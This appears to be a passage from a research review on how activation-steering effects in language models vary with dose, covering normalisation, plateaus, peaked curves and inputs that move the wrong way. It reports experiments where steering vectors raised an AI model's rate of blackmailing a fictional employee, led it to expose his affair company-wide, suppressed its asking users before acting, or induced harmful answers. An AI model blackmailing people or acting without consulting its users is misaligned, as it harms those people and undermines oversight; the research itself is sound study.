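The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which matters well before the extreme doses in the limit theorem. If each block rescales its input, what it reads depends on the direction of the activation and hardly at all on its length. Adding a vector changes the direction by less and less as the dose grows. If v is orthogonal to h, the activation turns by an angle θ, where

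$$\tan\theta = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \eta$$

and η is the relative size of the push, here measured against this activation's own length.

| Push relative to h (η) | Angle turned | Cosine with v | New length relative to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.97 | 4.12 |

A push half as long as the activation turns it by 27 degrees, but increasing the push from two activation lengths to four adds only 13 degrees. No dose can turn it by more than 90 degrees. A response that depended only on the angle would therefore saturate, even if it were proportional to the angle.

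Starting at a right angle is a reasonable approximation, since the cosines that Sofroniew and colleagues measured between emotion vectors and Claude's activations were close to zero. An activation that starts out pointing away from v follows a different curve. If its cosine with v is −0.80, pushes of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times its length move the cosine to −0.55, 0, 0.55 and 0.80. The steps are small, then large, then small, so the curve is S-shaped even without softmax.

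For small pushes, the turn is almost proportional to the dose. A push a tenth as long as the activation turns it by 5.7 degrees, and half that push turns it by 2.9. In the list-summing task, the cheating rate stopped rising because it had reached 100%, the highest rate possible. Geometry can't explain the plateau, because the vectors were at most a tenth as long as a typical activation.

Logit differences help tell these causes apart because softmax cannot make them level off. If they still level off, normalisation is an obvious candidate.

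### Angle and length as separate doses

If the angle produces the effect, α is an awkward dose because it changes both the angle and the length of the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tried to separate the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two datasets on sentiment, one on truthfulness and one on toxicity.

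They first tested whether the information about a concept is in an activation's direction or its length. For each dataset, they trained one classifier on the full activation, one on the activation scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the SST-2 dataset, the accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while classifiers trained on the length alone were between 45% and 58% accurate, close to guessing.

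This is good evidence that the model uses the direction of its activations to represent whether a review is positive. It is weaker evidence about how the model represents degrees of positivity, because the classifiers only had to separate two groups. Activations for ecstatic and mildly pleased reviews could point the same way but differ in length, and these tests would not detect that difference.

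In the steering tests, Aparin and Gaintseva turned every token's activation until its cosine with the concept direction reached a target γ, then multiplied its original length r by a factor β:

$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\,u\right)$$

Here y is the steered activation, s is the unit concept direction, and u is the unit vector along the part of the activation orthogonal to s. The table shows average results with the original length (β = 1) and with the length increased by 20% (β = 1.2). The task gain is the improvement in the target behaviour in percentage points. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, given here as a multiple of its unsteered value.

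| Target cosine γ | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.03 | 6.02 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.72 | 7.33 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.45 | 4.83 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

The extra length changes the task gain only slightly but cuts perplexity by almost half at the strongest setting. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability, so experimenters should set the two separately. They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. For example, when β = 1 and γ = 0.7 in the formula, the part of the activation orthogonal to the concept shrinks to 71% of the activation's original length, whereas ordinary addition would leave that part unchanged.

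Extra length helps mainly where steering has already done serious damage. It keeps perplexity to 84 times its normal value instead of 152 times, but the text is unlikely to be usable at either level. At γ = 0.3, where the task gain is already close to its maximum, length makes almost no difference. The angle isn't a complete measure of dose, because the task gain falls between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7 even though the activation keeps turning.

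Two other results are hard to reconcile with a simple role for length. Restoring the original lengths made little difference when the researchers had added the same vector to every token, but it made perplexity much worse at high doses when they had chosen a separate coefficient for each token to reach the same cosine. It isn't clear why length should matter so much more in the second case.

The length of the last prompt token's activation varied by about 8% around its average in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 53% in Gemma-2-9B. The same steering coefficient α therefore turns some activations much further than others, particularly in Gemma, and a curve plotted against α averages over these different angles. The experiments steered each model at only one layer, three-quarters of the way up, so the best combination of angle and length may differ at other layers.

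### Could the curve start flat?

In both the simplified model and the geometric account, something begins to change as soon as α moves away from zero. Research on activation plateaus suggests there may instead be a threshold. In their *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to an early activation in GPT-2 barely affected later layers, but a larger change affected them a great deal.

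*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern when researchers gradually move an activation from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changes while the activation stays within a region, but changes sharply when it crosses a boundary. Untrained models have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and model size.

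In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) trace the effect to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that apply a nonlinear function to each token's activation separately. Plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed. Plateaus still occurred in a version of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, so normalisation does not seem to be the cause.

One proposed explanation is error correction. If a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts overlap, and each one causes slight interference along the directions of others. Suppressing small activations along each direction would keep this interference from building up, and might also suppress a small dose of a steering vector.

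Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models process concept directions differently from other directions. They rotated the last token's activation at an early layer towards a direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far this moved the activation near the end of the model. The plateau, where the later activation barely moves, ended at smaller angles for difference-of-means directions such as gender and wealth than for random directions, and at smaller angles for a single concept than for a mixture of two.

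An equal mixture of two equally sensitive concept directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction needs alone. This follows from an exponent that the researchers fit across six models. The exponent would be 2 if only the total size of the push mattered, and it was about 2.3 for concept directions.

These experiments make a flat start plausible for small doses on single prompts, but they do not show that steering curves start flat. Their main measure is the distance between internal activations, which may not match changes in behaviour. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found similar results using KL divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities change. But KL divergence would start flat even without a plateau, because in the simplified model it grows with α² near zero while logit differences rise linearly.

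The usual conditions of a steering experiment also make a plateau harder to see. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement, but researchers often steer at middle layers rather than early ones. If thresholds differ between prompts, averaging across prompts would also blur them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no comparable plateaus around artificial activations built from sparse-autoencoder features. Once steering moves an activation away from its natural values, the model may no longer dampen further changes in the same way.

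In at least one behavioural test, any flat stretch of the dose-response curve was narrow. Adding the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the typical activation length raised Claude's blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. An addition of that size rotates a typical-length activation that is perpendicular to the vector by only about 3 degrees.

A better test would use closely spaced small doses on individual prompts and record the logit difference between two answers. Softmax alone can make the probability of an unlikely answer look flat at first, but a plateau would keep the logit difference flat as well.

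## Why does the effect sometimes peak and then fall?

The measured effect often falls at high doses because the model's text becomes incoherent, but it can also fall while the text is still fluent. Another behaviour may replace the one researchers are counting, or the concept may keep getting stronger until the chosen behaviour no longer measures it. All three cases produce a peaked curve, so researchers need a second measurement to tell them apart.

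### An inverted U across 50 behaviours

The broadest evidence of a peak comes from *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*). Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, formatting habits, personas such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they added a difference of means at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers.

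Trait expression rose with the steering coefficient, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering, possibly because a judge can still find features such as double spacing in text that makes no sense. But while steering worked for double spacing, it often did worse than a simple prompt at producing capital letters.

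The range of coefficients makes the fall look more prominent than the rise. Tan and colleagues, who also used multiples of a raw difference of means, stopped at a coefficient of 1.5, near the start of this range. Bas and Novak report that the slope of trait score against coefficient was negative for most personas. That slope alone would suggest that most of these vectors reduce the trait, even though they produce it at low doses.

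The peak also varied with the amount of data used to compute the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets peaked at lower coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient grew. Bas and Novak attribute this to larger samples being more stable, but they also observe that the raw difference between the two groups of activations shrinks as the dataset grows. A shorter vector changes the activations less at the same coefficient, so vector length may explain part of the shift.

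The general pattern of a rise and then a fall is more reliable than the ranking of behaviours. In the test of coefficients, personas had some of the highest peaks and personality traits had lower ones. The order was reversed in a comparison with prompting, where steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas.

The loss of coherence suggests that trait expression falls because the answers break down, but coherence was already falling while trait expression was still rising. A clearer test would average the trait scores of only the coherent answers at each dose. The scoring method may already do this to a small extent, because it treats an answer as missing when the judge gives too little probability to any number. If broken answers are often dropped this way, the averages at high doses come disproportionately from the more readable answers.

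### When an agent stops acting

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, measured actions instead of trait scores. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. In 50 scenarios, it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap built vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference) and counted how often the model used each tool.

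The table gives averages per scenario for two of the vectors, added at every token. Proactive calls are all tool calls except questions to the user. The effect size is Cohen's d, the change in the average number of proactive calls divided by the standard deviation.

| Vector and α | Questions to the user | Proactive calls | Effect size | Runs with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | – | 38% |
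| Autonomy, 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 22% |
| Autonomy, 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 1.01 | 30% |
| Autonomy, 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 1.04 | 36% |
| Autonomy, 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 100% |
| Tool use, 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 52% |
| Tool use, 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 0.63 | 58% |
| Tool use, 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 0.39 | 26% |

Yap describes the autonomy curve as a smooth inverted U, but the data fit a sudden drop equally well, because they include no dose between 3, where the effect is near its highest, and 5, where the model makes no calls at all. With the deference vector, proactive calls also rose and then collapsed. Oddly, this vector made the model ask the user for help less often, so the peak in calls is hardly a peak in deference.

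Yap reports that a middle dose makes the model worse at tool use before a higher dose moves it into a new stable behaviour. At α = 2, more runs contain no tool calls than without steering. At α = 3, the model makes many more calls, and 88% of them are web searches. But the average number of proactive calls rises at every dose. The effect size peaks at α = 2 because it depends on the spread of the calls as well as their average. An effect of only 0.39 for a gain of 3.7 calls implies a standard deviation of about 9.5 calls, so a few runs with very many searches probably account for much of the average. The curve for the same runs can therefore rise, peak or dip in the middle, depending on the measure.

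The persistence and risk-calibration vectors mostly stopped the model from asking questions without making it do anything else instead. Yap calls this pure suppression, which is slightly too strong because the best persistence dose also raised proactive calls (effect size 0.28). With 50 scenarios per condition, an effect that small could be noise.

The length of the vector did not predict the collapse. The tool-use vector, with a length of 23.84, added a push (length times α) of about 72 at α = 3, and the model still made calls in 74% of runs. One layer later, the autonomy vector added a push of only 53 at α = 5, and the model made no calls. At α = 3, the autonomy vector (length 10.58) still worked while the deference vector (length 28.54) collapsed, but this comparison alone proves little because the longer vector is the one that failed.

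These results also show that a poor measure can hide a breakdown. One of Yap's measures counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything. At α = 5 every run meets this standard because the model does nothing, so the collapse would look like perfect autonomy on this measure alone. At α = 2, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors had an effect size of 1.29 on the same measure, larger than the autonomy vector's 0.94.

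### Too angry for blackmail

In the fictional office where the model learns of Kyle's affair, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the blackmail rate peaked when the "angry" vector was applied at a strength of around +0.025, and declined at higher strengths. At +0.1, the model emailed the whole company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail.

After reading the transcripts, Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that extreme anger appears to disrupt the model's planning. Blackmail requires some restraint, because a secret is only useful as a threat while it remains secret. The email is fluent and names the right people, but it is angrier than a discreet threat would be. The fall is also unlikely to come from the text breaking down, because the peak comes at such a small dose. The "desperate" vector still produced frequent blackmail at twice that strength.

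Sofroniew and colleagues do not report a rating of anger at each dose, which would show whether anger keeps growing after blackmail declines. Their separate test of sycophancy offers some indirect support for the idea that it does. Adding the "angry" vector made the model's replies harsher, while its effect on sycophancy varied with steering strength. Harshness seems to be a better measure of anger than blackmail, which also depends on planning.

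The same problem arose without steering. In a few unsteered transcripts with unusually low activation along "calm", the model told the whole company without making a threat first, so these transcripts did not count as blackmail.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a researcher adds a fear vector to stories about a lost hiker and counts how often the hiker hides. The count rises and then falls. If the strongest dose produces "dark dark dark dark", the text has broken down. If the hiker starts telling jokes, another behaviour has replaced hiding. If the hiker runs screaming through the trees, fear has kept growing and hiding has stopped measuring it. The count of hiding is the same in all three cases, but other measurements differ:

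| Cause of the fall | Coherence | Other behaviours | Direct rating of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text breaks down | Falls | None clearly takes over | Falls or becomes meaningless |
| Another behaviour takes over | Stays high | One becomes more common | Levels off or falls |
| The concept outgrows the measure | Stays high | A stronger expression may appear | Keeps rising |

Yap's autonomy results contain two different falls. In the first, the model acts instead of asking. Questions to the user drop from 1.46 at α = 1 to 0.12 at α = 2, while proactive calls more than double and fewer runs than normal have no calls. The rise in questions before this drop was not statistically significant, so the peak may be noise. In the second fall, between α = 3 and α = 5, proactive calls vanish as well and nothing replaces them, which suggests that the model is breaking down.

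Counting a second behaviour doesn't always explain why the first becomes less common. In the blackmail scenario, public exposure replaces a private threat, but it also expresses more anger. To tell whether one behaviour has only replaced another or the concept has kept getting stronger in ways the original measure misses, judges would need to rate the concept itself, preferably without knowing the dose.

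Coherence scores can also miss damage, because an answer can read well after steering has made the model less able to answer correctly. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared coherence with factual accuracy when steering two Llama models. Accuracy was 30–35% for answers with coherence near 1 and 70–90% for those that scored 5. But the correlation across individual answers was only about 0.30, so coherence accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Yap instead uses the share of runs without tool calls, which is a cruder measure because the unsteered model makes no calls in 38% of runs, and presumably nothing is broken in those.

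Another test is to repair the activations and see whether the behaviour returns. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a separate model on ordinary activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards the region where ordinary ones lie. With this correction, steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a better combination of concept strength and fluency. This supports the idea that steering damages text partly by pushing activations out of that region. If an effect peaks because the model can no longer write coherently at higher doses, the correction should move the peak to a higher dose. It should make less difference to the fall in blackmail under extreme anger, where the model can still write coherently but no longer makes a threat.

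### Why a concept can rise while its score falls

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that a target concept's total probability only rises with dose in their simplified model. The measured peaks do not directly contradict this proof, because it concerns the next token, while trait scores, tool calls and blackmail depend on whole texts or sequences of actions.

Steering can make a concept's words more likely while lowering a judge's score for the text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found that strong steering towards toxicity often made models repeat toxic words in loops instead of writing a summary. Toxic words had become more likely at each step, as the theory predicts, but a judge looking for a toxic summary could give the output a low score because it contains no summary.

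The judge's instructions may help explain why studies report different curve shapes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a judge that accepted nonsense and found mostly S-shaped curves, while Bas and Novak used separate scoring instructions for each trait and found peaks. The studies also used different vectors and doses, so the judge's effect is uncertain. Scoring the same outputs with both judges would measure it.

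Blackmail also differs from the theory's concepts because it has no set of words of its own. It is more like the single token "worried" in the earlier three-token example. If the analogy holds, a milder expression of anger should peak when a stronger one overtakes it.

Breakdown requires something that the simplified model leaves out. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds a "validity decay", a loss of capability as the activation moves away from the region that training has shaped. The measured preference then combines the gain from moving along the direction with this loss. A simple version multiplies the two:

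$$R(\alpha) = g(\alpha)\,D(\alpha)$$

Here R is the measured response, g is the average trait score of intact answers, and D is the share of answers that are intact, with broken answers scoring zero. In this invented example, g never falls:

| α | Score of intact answers (g) | Share intact (D) | Measured response (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 38 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.80 | 48 |
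| 3 | 70 | 0.40 | 28 |
| 4 | 75 | 0.10 | 7.5 |

The response peaks where the proportional gain in g equals the proportional loss in D. Between α = 1 and α = 2, g grows by 50% while D shrinks by only 16%, so the response still rises. A trait score can therefore keep rising after coherence has started to fall, as Bas and Novak observed.

The equation explains little by itself, since suitable choices of g and D can fit almost any peak. Researchers can test it only if they measure D separately, for example by scoring coherence without reference to the trait.

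### What control costs in summaries

Braun and colleagues measured how much text quality declines as steering gives more control. They steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of summaries. With Llama 8B, topic scores rose as steering strength increased to 2, then fell at 5, where the text had degraded.

GPT-5 mini also rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the source. These summaries were presumably steered for readability, since their simplicity scores change so much with the dose. The automated score comes from a smaller model trained to rate readability, and higher values mean easier text.

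| α | Simplicity | Automated readability | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | −1.8 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | −2.4 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | −1.9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.6 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | −0.8 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

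A steering dose of 0.5 gives nearly all the available gain in simplicity with almost no loss of fluency. Raising the dose to 2 cuts fluency by more than half and makes the summaries less simple.

At the negative end, where steering should make the text more complex, breakdown extends the apparent effect on the judge's simplicity score instead of creating a peak as it does at the positive end. The score keeps falling all the way to α = −5, as it should in a monotonic response, even though fluency has dropped to 0.24. The judge was rating how simple and clear the text was, and broken text is neither. The automated score does reverse at the negative end, rising from −2.4 to −1.8.

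Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that suit the steering and then, at higher strengths, repeats words. In one example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarised an article about the airline Finnair, which had faced criticism after wrongly claiming that it did not fly over Ukraine. With steering towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the summary reported praise for the airline's efforts to reassure passengers. The summary is wrong about the main event, but a fluency check would not catch the error.

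Larger models remained coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Combining steering with a prompt reduced the dose required. On Gemma 12B, steering at ±0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at ±1.5. Skipping tokens whose activations already lay further along the direction than the average positive example reduced the damage but also weakened control.

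### Where should the curve stop?

When a loss of coherence causes the fall, it is reasonable to judge whether a direction represents a concept using only the doses below that point, because incoherent text provides little evidence about whether a vector represents fear or anger. But any curve that rises to a peak becomes monotonic if the researcher stops at the peak.

A meaningless vector can pass a dose-response test if the researcher sees the results before choosing which doses to include. Five unrelated responses rarely rise at every step, but if the researcher discards every response after the highest, the remaining ones form an unbroken rise of at least one step 34% of the time and at least two steps 14% of the time.

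In Yap's autonomy data, whether the measured averages are monotonic depends on the exact limit set on the share of runs without tool calls. With a limit of one third, the steered doses α = 1 and α = 2 remain, and proactive calls rise from 0.88 to 2.10. A limit of 40% also admits α = 3, where proactive calls fall to 1.92, though that drop is small enough to be noise. The one-third limit would also reject the unsteered model.

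Some studies count only coherent answers, so the measured effect can fall when strong steering degrades the output. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector from a model trained to write insecure code made another model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They counted an answer only if it was harmful and scored above 50 for coherence. They took this definition from earlier work on fine-tuned models, so they had less freedom to choose a convenient threshold. The rate of such answers rose at lower strengths and fell at higher ones as the output degenerated.

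This combined rate, the share of all answers that are both coherent and harmful, can fall even as the remaining coherent answers become more often harmful. If it falls from 30% to 8% while the share of coherent answers falls from 50% to 10%, the harmful share of coherent answers rises from 60% to 80%. Researchers can calculate that share by dividing the number of coherent harmful answers by the number of coherent answers, but the prompts that still produce coherent answers at high doses may not be typical.

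*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search to find the coefficient at which each steering method reaches a target average coherence, then estimates trait expression at that coefficient. This compares the methods fairly because each has to preserve the same level of coherence. However, it gives only one point per method, so it cannot show whether trait expression rises smoothly up to that point.

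By contrast, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) chooses the coefficient that gives the best steering performance and then measures how much it reduces performance on other tasks. This helps answer a practical question about the strongest available effect, but it doesn't test monotonicity, because the choice of dose depends on the same response that such a test would measure.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest searching only doses below the point where the output clearly degenerates, for example where a few tokens take most of the probability or the output no longer depends on the prompt. These signs do not depend on the trait score, so they make a better cut-off for a dose-response test. Researchers should still set the exact limit before they see the trait curve, preferably using separate prompts, and publish the results for doses beyond it. Without those results, readers cannot tell whether the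 response levelled off, fell gradually or collapsed at the next dose.

A coherence limit can also remove strong expressions of the concept. Judges may give low coherence scores to a furious rant because it is repetitive, or to a committed vegan persona because it ignores the question. When the text stays fluent, the limit may remove nothing. The "angry" curve would probably still peak near +0.025 under any reasonable coherence cut-off, because the email that exposes Kyle is readable.

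## Why do some inputs move the wrong way?

Suppose adding a vector gives a slope of +2 on 60 of 100 inputs and −1 on the other 40. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of propensities, so the slope of the average curve equals the average of the individual slopes, which here is (60 × 2 − 40 × 1)/100 = 0.8. A plot of only the average would show a rising line, even though steering makes 40% of the inputs less likely to show the behaviour and no input has a slope near 0.8.

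In multiple-choice tests, the share of inputs that move the wrong way ranges from a few per cent to about half, depending on the behaviour. One known cause is that steering vectors also make particular answer letters or words more likely. The remaining cases are less well understood, although on the worst datasets the share is about what a vector with no average effect would produce.

### Slopes for single inputs

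Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse this variation in detail. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets and fitted a separate slope for each test input. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test other models' opinions and behaviour.

Slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes. In a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal, the slopes formed a single peak around a high median. Two peaks were more common in datasets with low medians, and also appeared in a dataset about preferring small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones. In some of the datasets with two peaks, one peak lay below zero. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that their slopes were negative.

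A poor choice of layer is probably not the main reason. Tan and colleagues steered each model at one fixed layer, then searched all the layers again on the datasets with the worst results. The best layer was nearly always the one they had already chosen. However, they looked for the best layer for each dataset as a whole, so some inputs might still respond better at another layer.

Behaviours that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in others. The datasets' average slopes had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two main models, Llama and Qwen, and correlations were also high when Tan and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. The amount of variation among inputs within each dataset was less consistent across models, with a correlation of 0.47 between Llama and Qwen.

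### A preference for certain answers

Many of the questions have "Yes" and "No" as lettered answers, such as "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The answer that matches the behaviour can therefore be any of four combinations of letter and word. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data, but steering still worked better for some combinations than for others. It generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes". The letter that worked better depended on the dataset. For example, it was B on the dataset about neutral goals and A on one about self-awareness.

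They call this steerability bias. It affects the slope of the curve, whereas an ordinary preference for one answer affects where the curve starts. If a model already prefers A by one logit, subtracting that logit at every coefficient lowers the whole curve but leaves the slope unchanged, so the usual corrections for answer preferences can't remove steerability bias.

A simple model shows how much damage it can do. Let b be the part of the slope that comes from the behaviour and c the part that comes from favouring A. The slopes for questions with matching answers A and B are then

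$$s_A = b + c, \qquad s_B = b - c$$

With b = 0.5 and c = 1.5, the slopes are 2 and −1, as in the opening example. If the letters are balanced, half the inputs are anti-steerable even though the vector promotes the behaviour equally on all of them. The distribution of slopes also has two peaks.

If all other differences between inputs add a variance of σ², the letter accounts for c²/(c² + σ²) of the total. With c = 1.5 and σ = 1, that is 69%. Tan and colleagues calculated how much of the measured variance the letter accounts for, then how much more "Yes" or "No" accounts for. Together the two explain a large part of the variance on some datasets but leave most of it unexplained on others.

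The bias survives balanced training data, which is puzzling. The difference between the two activations in a pair contains the behaviour plus whatever distinguishes A from B when the matching answer is A, and the behaviour minus that same letter difference when the matching answer is B. Averaging equal numbers of each kind of pair should cancel the effect of the letters and leave the behaviour.

Some inputs may move the wrong way because the behaviour's own direction overlaps with one that later layers use to choose a letter. Or the vector may come from the wrong token position. Tan and colleagues record activations at the answer letter, after the model has chosen, but add the vector at the last token of the prompt, while the model is still choosing. Later layers may use the same vector differently at the two positions. Tan and colleagues write that the failures are still not entirely understood.

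### Predicting which behaviours will steer

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict reliable steering. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, computing each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 questions. About a third of all test inputs moved the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

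Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, gives a fuller account of two predictors. The first is how well the training pairs agree. Each pair i has its own activation difference Δᵢ, and the steering vector v is the average of these. Agreement is the average cosine between the two:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

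Suppose two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. Two other pairs have differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are just as long, but their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it.

Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because the conflicting parts cancel. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, agreement would be the inverse of this ratio, which gives a cosine of about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least. So even when steering works well, most of the difference between the two prompts in a pair is not along the steering vector.

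The vector's shorter length may explain part of the weaker average effect. It doesn't explain why some inputs move the wrong way, because lengthening a vector makes a linear response steeper without changing the sign of its slope.

The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes of training activations. Braun projects them onto the vector and computes the discriminability index:

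$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)}}$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean projections of the two classes, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped distributions, only about 2% of each class lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and the figure is 31%. Measuring d′ is a reading test with just two doses, and directions with a higher d′ also tend to steer more reliably.

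Both predictors have statistically significant rank correlations with a dataset's steerability, its average steering effect, and its share of inputs that move the wrong way. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance at the 5% level, so a significant predictor can still be inaccurate. The two predictors are also correlated with each other, so together they provide less evidence than two independent findings would. Each gives only one number for a whole dataset, which can help predict whether a behaviour will have many anti-steerable inputs but not which inputs those will be.

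### Does more agreement make steering better?

Braun warns that the correlations do not establish a cause, and one experiment in the thesis also gives reason for caution. Braun computed vectors from the usual prompt pairs, which differ only in the answer, and from six other types of prompt. These added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both.

The added text made the training pairs agree much more. With instructions and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough on most datasets to produce a vector whose cosine similarity to the full-data vector was above 0.95. But none of the seven types steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the type.

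Raising agreement in this way did not make steering reliable. A likely reason is that every pair in a dataset contains the same instruction, so the differences agree partly because of the shared text. Braun also acknowledges that all the test questions used the original format, which may have favoured vectors from the original prompts.

The answer letters could also affect agreement. If each difference is a behaviour component plus or minus a letter component at right angles to it, a larger letter component lowers its cosine with the average. Low agreement may therefore mean that the behaviour has no consistent direction, or only that the behaviour component is small compared with the difference between A and B.

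Braun repeated the separation test with two other directions, from logistic regression and from linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for how each class is spread out. These directions separated the classes with little or no overlap, even on datasets where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that the difference of means misses them, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to find the directions. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with that many dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate two groups of this size even if their labels are random. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, point out this problem and reduce the number of dimensions before training their own classifiers. Separation on new activations would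 be better evidence.

### One term for different measurements

The rates from Tan and Braun are not directly comparable, because the two define anti-steerable differently. Tan and colleagues use the slope across all seven of their coefficients. Braun compares the propensity at α = 1 with the propensity without steering, and calls the input anti-steerable if it is lower. The definitions agree for a straight line but can disagree for a curve that bends. Here are two invented inputs:

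| Input | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope | Effect at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.64 | −1 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.64 | +1 |

Input P is anti-steerable only by Braun's definition. Subtracting the vector reduces the behaviour as intended, which makes the overall slope positive, but adding the vector reduces it too. Input Q is anti-steerable only by Tan's definition, since both adding and subtracting the vector increase the behaviour. For someone who only plans to add the vector, steering works as intended on Q but not on P.

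Other researchers use the word more loosely. *What Can We Actually Steer?* applies it to whole concepts. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses it for the roughly one-quarter of prompts that barely respond at ordinary strengths. Barely responding is a different problem from moving the wrong way. A coefficient of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. On an input with a negative slope, a larger dose would make the result worse.

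### What a useless vector would do

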